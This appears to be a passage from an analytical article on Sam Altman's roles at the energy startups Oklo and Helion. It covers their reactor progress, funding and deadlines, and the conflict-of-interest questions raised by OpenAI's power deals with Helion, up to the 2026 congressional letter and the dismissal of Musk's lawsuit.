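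Like Oklo, X-energy planned to go public through a SPAC, but it called off its merger in October 2023 because of poor market conditions. Oklo completed its own merger seven months later, and Altman's fame probably helped. Yet X-energy raised about $500 million from Amazon and others in 2024, more than Oklo received from AltC. Altman helped Oklo raise money faster than it otherwise would have, but a good reactor company could raise it without him.

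The effect of Altman's reputation is harder to assess, because no buyer has said publicly that it signed with Oklo because of him. The podcast's host brought him up repeatedly and called him one of the world's most important thinkers. Few reactor companies of Oklo's size could count on that kind of attention from the data centre industry, and it may have helped Oklo reach customers. But Meta, which competes with OpenAI, made its agreement after he had left, so by 2026 Oklo could win a major customer without him as chairman.

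### What Oklo has built so far

Oklo's technical progress has been much slower than its sales. It submitted its first licence application on 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Cochran said the company had expected to give the NRC much of its information in face-to-face audits, which the pandemic made very difficult. In January 2022 the NRC denied the application because Oklo had failed to provide information on several key topics. Such denials are rare (Camacho, 2025, *Nuclear startup Oklo returns to NRC after rare rejection*). Cochran stressed that the NRC wanted more information and had not found errors. His account is consistent with the fact that the NRC left Oklo free to apply again, but the company had had 22 months to supply the missing information.

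The reactor that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned down was also very different from today's Aurora. According to the NRC, it was to produce 1.5 megawatts and move its heat through heat pipes, which are sealed tubes that need no pumps. The current design is 50 times as powerful and uses liquid sodium as coolant. Oklo therefore can't just add the missing information to its old application, though it can draw on data from a similar U.S. government reactor that ran for 30 years and produced about 20 megawatts.

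Oklo is now building the first Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory under Department of Energy oversight, and plans to seek NRC approval for commercial operation later. It held a groundbreaking ceremony in September 2025. The following February, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CX-271013* (2026) described work that was still early and non-nuclear, including temporary power lines and a well. In mid-2026 the NRC approved Aurora's principal design criteria, the basic safety and performance requirements the design must meet. This doesn't allow Oklo to run the plant, but Oklo (2026) said it could refer to the approval in future applications to avoid repeating some of the review.

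The company has had more success with Groves, a test reactor in Texas that took less than a year to build and started up in August 2026. It was the fifth reactor in a Department of Energy pilot programme to start up. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act Determination* (2026) describes it as a "zero-power" facility, which means it sustains a chain reaction but produces almost no heat. Oklo built it to show that it can design and build such a facility safely, and to gain experience for later isotope reactors. Groves therefore shows that Oklo can finish a small nuclear project quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about Aurora, which has to run hot for years, circulate liquid sodium and drive a turbine.

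Oklo plans to start selling electricity from the Idaho plant in 2028, years later than it promised Compass or AltC's investors. In March 2025 it was still aiming for late 2027 or early 2028. NucNet puts commercial deployment in the early 2030s.

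## Helion, OpenAI and Altman's conflicting interests

Altman became chairman of the fusion company Helion in the same year he became chairman of Oklo, and both companies aim to deliver their first commercial electricity in 2028. Most of the evidence about his conflicts of interest concerns Helion, because he owns a far larger share of it than of Oklo and OpenAI has signed agreements with it.

### Helion's money, customers and deadlines

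David Kirtley, who had worked on fusion rockets, founded Helion with three others in 2013. The next year, Y Combinator and Mithril Capital, which also backed Oklo, invested $1.5 million, according to a post on Y Combinator's blog. Kirtley said then that Helion could build a reactor that broke even on energy within three years. Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015. Kirtley told Blum (2026), in *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*, that Altman regularly asked how the company could move faster. Cochran remembered him doing the same at Oklo.

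Most fusion designs would use heat to make steam and turn a turbine, as fission plants do. Helion's machine collides two bodies of plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, and squeezes them with magnets. As fusion heats the plasma, its magnetic field changes and drives a current through the surrounding coils. If this works, Helion can leave out the turbine and build smaller machines.

In 2021 Helion raised $500 million, of which Altman personally supplied $375 million. Investors promised another $1.7 billion if Helion met certain milestones, Power Technology reported. Helion can't have received all of that, because by June 2026 it had raised only $1.5 billion in total. Altman said he had put all his liquid wealth into Helion and Retro Biosciences, a company working to extend lifespans, according to Fortune (2024).

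Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy electricity from Helion's first commercial plant, starting in 2028. The plant, Orion, is under construction in Malaga, Washington, and should eventually produce 50 megawatts. ImpactAlpha's *Helion Energy snags $425 million to commercialize fusion energy by 2028* notes that the contract includes penalties if Helion misses the date, which makes it a firmer commitment than most of Oklo's deals with data centre companies. The steelmaker Nucor also plans a 500-megawatt plant with Helion for the 2030s. OpenAI was not the buyer in the 2023 contract, but Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so the contract already linked Altman's job to his investment in Helion.

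Helion's valuation has risen sharply, though its output is still zero. Helion (2025) announced that a funding round in January 2025 valued it at $5.425 billion, with Altman and the Japanese investment group SoftBank among the investors. Mathur reported for Reuters that Thrive Capital led another round in June 2026 at $15.5 billion, nearly three times as much. Between the two rounds, Helion's seventh prototype, Polaris, heated plasma to 150 million degrees Celsius. Commercial fusion is thought to need about 100 million degrees, but a plasma hotter than that can still use more electricity than it returns.

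That September, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that Helion had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now promised "initial operations" that year without defining the term. Its public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, had told a conference that Orion would not reach 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the Microsoft contract required the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year, which leaves open how much electricity it must supply.

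Helion had also lowered its goal for Polaris. In 2021 it expected the prototype to demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. By September 2026 the goal was only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more than it made. Helion said "net electricity" had no clear definition in the industry and caused confusion. But the usual meaning is simple enough, and a power plant has to produce net electricity to have any to sell.

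Two physicists raised deeper doubts in papers published in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's ions, the charged nuclei that fuse, can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the ions cool, but only a working machine can settle the dispute. Nicolas told Neuhauser that he was on the pessimistic side about every fusion company, but Helion's record also counts against its timetable, since the three years Kirtley asked for in 2014 ended in 2017.

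A week after Neuhauser's article, investors added $35 million to Helion's June round, bringing the round to $500 million, according to Stiffler (2026) in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*. In October the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million to develop the high-voltage chips that power its magnets. In return, the government would take a minority stake, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD, 4 şirketin çip ve kritik malzeme çalışmalarına 389 milyon dolar destek*.

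### OpenAI as a customer

Altman testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against him and the company. He said he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). In June 2024, The Wall Street Journal revealed that the two companies were in talks and said that Altman had recused himself, as Axios noted at the time. The companies signed an agreement that year, while he was still Helion's chairman.

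The agreement gave OpenAI a chance to buy power later. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any from Helion, GeekWire reported. He knew of a second agreement, made in March 2026, but said he wasn't familiar with its details.

On 23 March 2026 Altman announced that he had left Helion's board because Helion and OpenAI were starting to explore working together "at significant scale". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026) reported that he would keep his financial interest and stay out of any negotiations. The same day, Axios reported, citing a single source, that talks on a power deal were already advanced. OpenAI would get a guaranteed share of Helion's production, initially 12.5%, with a goal of 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035. If the talks were that advanced, much of the bargaining took place while Altman was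 both chairman of Helion and head of OpenAI, even if he took no part in it.

Those amounts are far beyond anything Helion has built. Helion would need 100 machines of 50 megawatts each to supply OpenAI with 5 gigawatts, and 1,000 to supply it with 50. If the first reached full power at the start of 2029, the earliest date Helion now gives, the company would have to finish about one more every week to reach 100 by the end of 2030, and then one every two days for the next five years to reach 1,000. If OpenAI's 5 gigawatts were only 12.5% of Helion's output, Helion would need 800 machines by 2030.

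The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* (2026) pointed out that the deal depended on many unmet conditions, including a site where Helion could produce the power. OpenAI would therefore risk little by signing. Helion could benefit immediately, because a famous customer makes it easier for a company without revenue to raise money.

The Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had also wanted OpenAI to invest in Helion. He proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million at a valuation of about $35 billion, according to the Journal's account as quoted in a letter to him from the House Oversight Committee (2026). Some OpenAI employees stayed out of an internal chat channel about the idea because they worried that their comments might end up in court. OpenAI refused to invest but took rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, according to Shopifreaks' summary of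 the same article, *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026).

Altman would have gained on paper from that investment. He confirmed in court that he owned about a third of Helion, and financial disclosures in the case valued his stake at about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of the $5.4 billion valuation. OpenAI would have bought about 1.4% of Helion for $500 million, and the new price would have raised the value of Altman's stake to around $10.5 billion, a gain of nearly $18 for every dollar OpenAI spent. He couldn't easily have sold at that price. But the Journal has reported that he pledged his start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit that he uses to invest in other companies, so a higher valuation can be useful to him even if he never sells.

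At the lower price investors paid in June, his stake would be worth about $4.5 billion if he kept his shares and Helion issued few others outside the round. The agreement with OpenAI may have helped raise that price, and the Journal reported that Helion used the agreement to attract investors. The record temperature and the general rush to secure power for AI may also have contributed.

### Leaving Oklo

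Altman left Oklo almost a year before he left Helion. Oklo announced on 22 April 2025 that he was stepping down as it explored partnerships with AI companies, "including potentially with OpenAI". DeWitte took over as chairman and remained chief executive.

News organisations gave two reasons for Altman's decision to step down as chairman. Dalton (2025), in *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo*, wrote that he wanted to avoid a conflict of interest before Oklo and OpenAI discussed a supply agreement, as the Financial Times also reported. CNBC, in a story carried as NBC Miami's *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo board chair*, stressed that Oklo would be freer to deal with OpenAI or other big cloud companies. Both reasons make sense. A rival of OpenAI might not want to reveal its data centre plans to a supplier chaired by Altman, and Meta did sign with Oklo nine months later. Oklo's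 shares fell 12% in after-hours trading, so some investors apparently valued his presence more than the greater freedom to make such deals.

OpenAI does not seem to have bought anything from Oklo since. Neither company has announced a deal. A list shown at the Musk trial has nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI and in which Altman had held shares, and Oklo is not one of them. The list gives values for the end of 2025, so it doesn't rule out a later agreement.

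It is also unclear whether he kept his Oklo shares. The announcement doesn't mention them, and the later ownership table suggests only that he held no more than about 5% in April 2026. This became harder to find out after he left the board, because American directors must report trades in their company's shares, but former directors with small holdings mostly don't have to.

| | Oklo | Helion |
|---|---|---|
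| Altman's time as chairman | 2015 to April 2025 | 2015 to March 2026 |
| His stake | Probably 5% or less in April 2026, possibly none | About a third at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI agreements before he left | None known | One in 2024 |
| OpenAI agreements in the month he left or later | None known | One in March 2026 |

Altman left Oklo before any known agreement with OpenAI, but he stayed at Helion for well over a year after OpenAI had signed one. The Next Web nevertheless called the two exits an identical pattern.

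### What recusal and resignation can fix

Altman's defenders can point to the risks he took. In 2021 he supplied three quarters of Helion's largest round to that point, though the company was years from selling anything, and he had backed Oklo when few venture funds would invest in reactors. Some useful energy companies would never get started without people willing to take such risks. His defenders also say he handled the resulting conflicts properly. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, has maintained that Altman was open about his investments. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and then left the board so the companies could explore partnerships. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign the agreement.

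Critics answer that he gains from a deal no matter who signs it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at the trial that Altman had used his position at OpenAI to increase the value of his personal investments. The conflict is greater because Altman owns no direct equity in OpenAI. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, roughly $30 million of the benefit would go to him as an owner of Helion, and he would bear no direct share of OpenAI's loss. The same overpayment to Oklo would bring him at most $5 million, because his stake there is no more than 5%. His public warnings about scarce energy could also raise the value of both holdings, and recusing himself from negotiations would not prevent that.

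If Altman recuses himself, he can't accept a worse price for OpenAI to get a better one for Helion, and other people have to justify the decision. OpenAI's refusal to invest $500 million suggests that its other leaders could turn him down on a proposal that mattered greatly to him.

But when Molo asked what the recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". It did not cover suggesting Helion to the board or vouching for it. He also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing, and doing so while he chaired Helion's board. Employees who negotiated with Helion knew that their chief executive owned much of it and wanted the deal.

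Altman used the word "recusal" even more loosely about Reddit, in which he held a large stake when OpenAI negotiated a content deal with it in 2024. He took part in the talks at the board's request, as the person who knew most about the matter. He told the court that other people were in the room, that the board would approve the final terms and that this was "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". This arrangement was board oversight, which is a weaker protection than staying out of the negotiation.

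Recusal also works only if the person who takes over the decision has no interest in it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a backer of Helion too and, according to the House committee's letter, holds a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Brockman helped decide on Helion, Altman's recusal passed the decision to another person who stood to gain.

Altman's resignation from Helion's board resolved the conflict between his duties to Helion and to OpenAI. As chairman, he owed Helion loyalty and saw its confidential plans, so he could not fully serve both companies while they were bargaining with each other. He said the two roles had become untenable. After March 2026 he no longer had a duty to get Helion a good price, but he still owned about a third of its shares, so he had almost the same financial reason to want one.

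To remove that reason, Altman would have to sell his stake in Helion or give the gains away. Selling such a large part of a private company would be hard, and might deter other investors when Helion needed money. OpenAI could instead invite competing bids and let directors with no stake in Helion compare them. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Helion's rival Commonwealth Fusion Systems, so a technology company can want fusion power without its chief executive owning the supplier. The proposed 50 gigawatts is 250 times as much, which makes an independent check more important.

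The argument that nobody else would fund these companies has also become weaker since 2015 and 2021, when it was a good reason for Altman to invest. By 2026 Helion had investors including Thrive, SoftBank and Lightspeed, and Oklo could sell shares to the public, so neither company needed OpenAI's money or name just to keep its idea alive. The argument does not justify relaxing the rules for a deal between OpenAI and a company that Altman partly owns.

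Disclosure has improved, mostly under pressure. The Journal reported that some of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 felt they knew too little about his investments to judge how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. After OpenAI reinstated him, a new board created an audit committee to review such conflicts and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but never published the details. Taylor's defence may be accurate about what this later board knew, but the public did not learn how much of Helion Altman owned until the trial.

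### The scrutiny of 2026

In a letter dated 8 May 2026, the House committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and audit committee records by 22 May. He wanted to know whether money from nonprofits, such as the one that founded OpenAI, was inflating the value of companies in which the nonprofits' executives held shares. The letter relies largely on press reports and makes no finding against Altman. Wieder reports in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the letter.

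Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's documents before its planned listing. They were concerned that state pension funds and small investors would end up owning OpenAI through index funds and could lose from any self-dealing, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. The SEC declined to comment. The concern about self-dealing would apply much more to Helion than to some of Altman's other holdings, such as the chip maker Cerebras. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, but Altman's stake was worth only $3.2 million in the trial exhibit.

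Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI and award $150 billion in damages. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported former directors' testimony that they had dismissed Altman over doubts about his honesty and candour, and over his resistance to board oversight. When Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so." OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk, who had started his own AI company before suing, was trying to sabotage a competitor.

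On 18 May an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to NPR's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026), and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The court did not decide whether Altman had put his own investments ahead of OpenAI.
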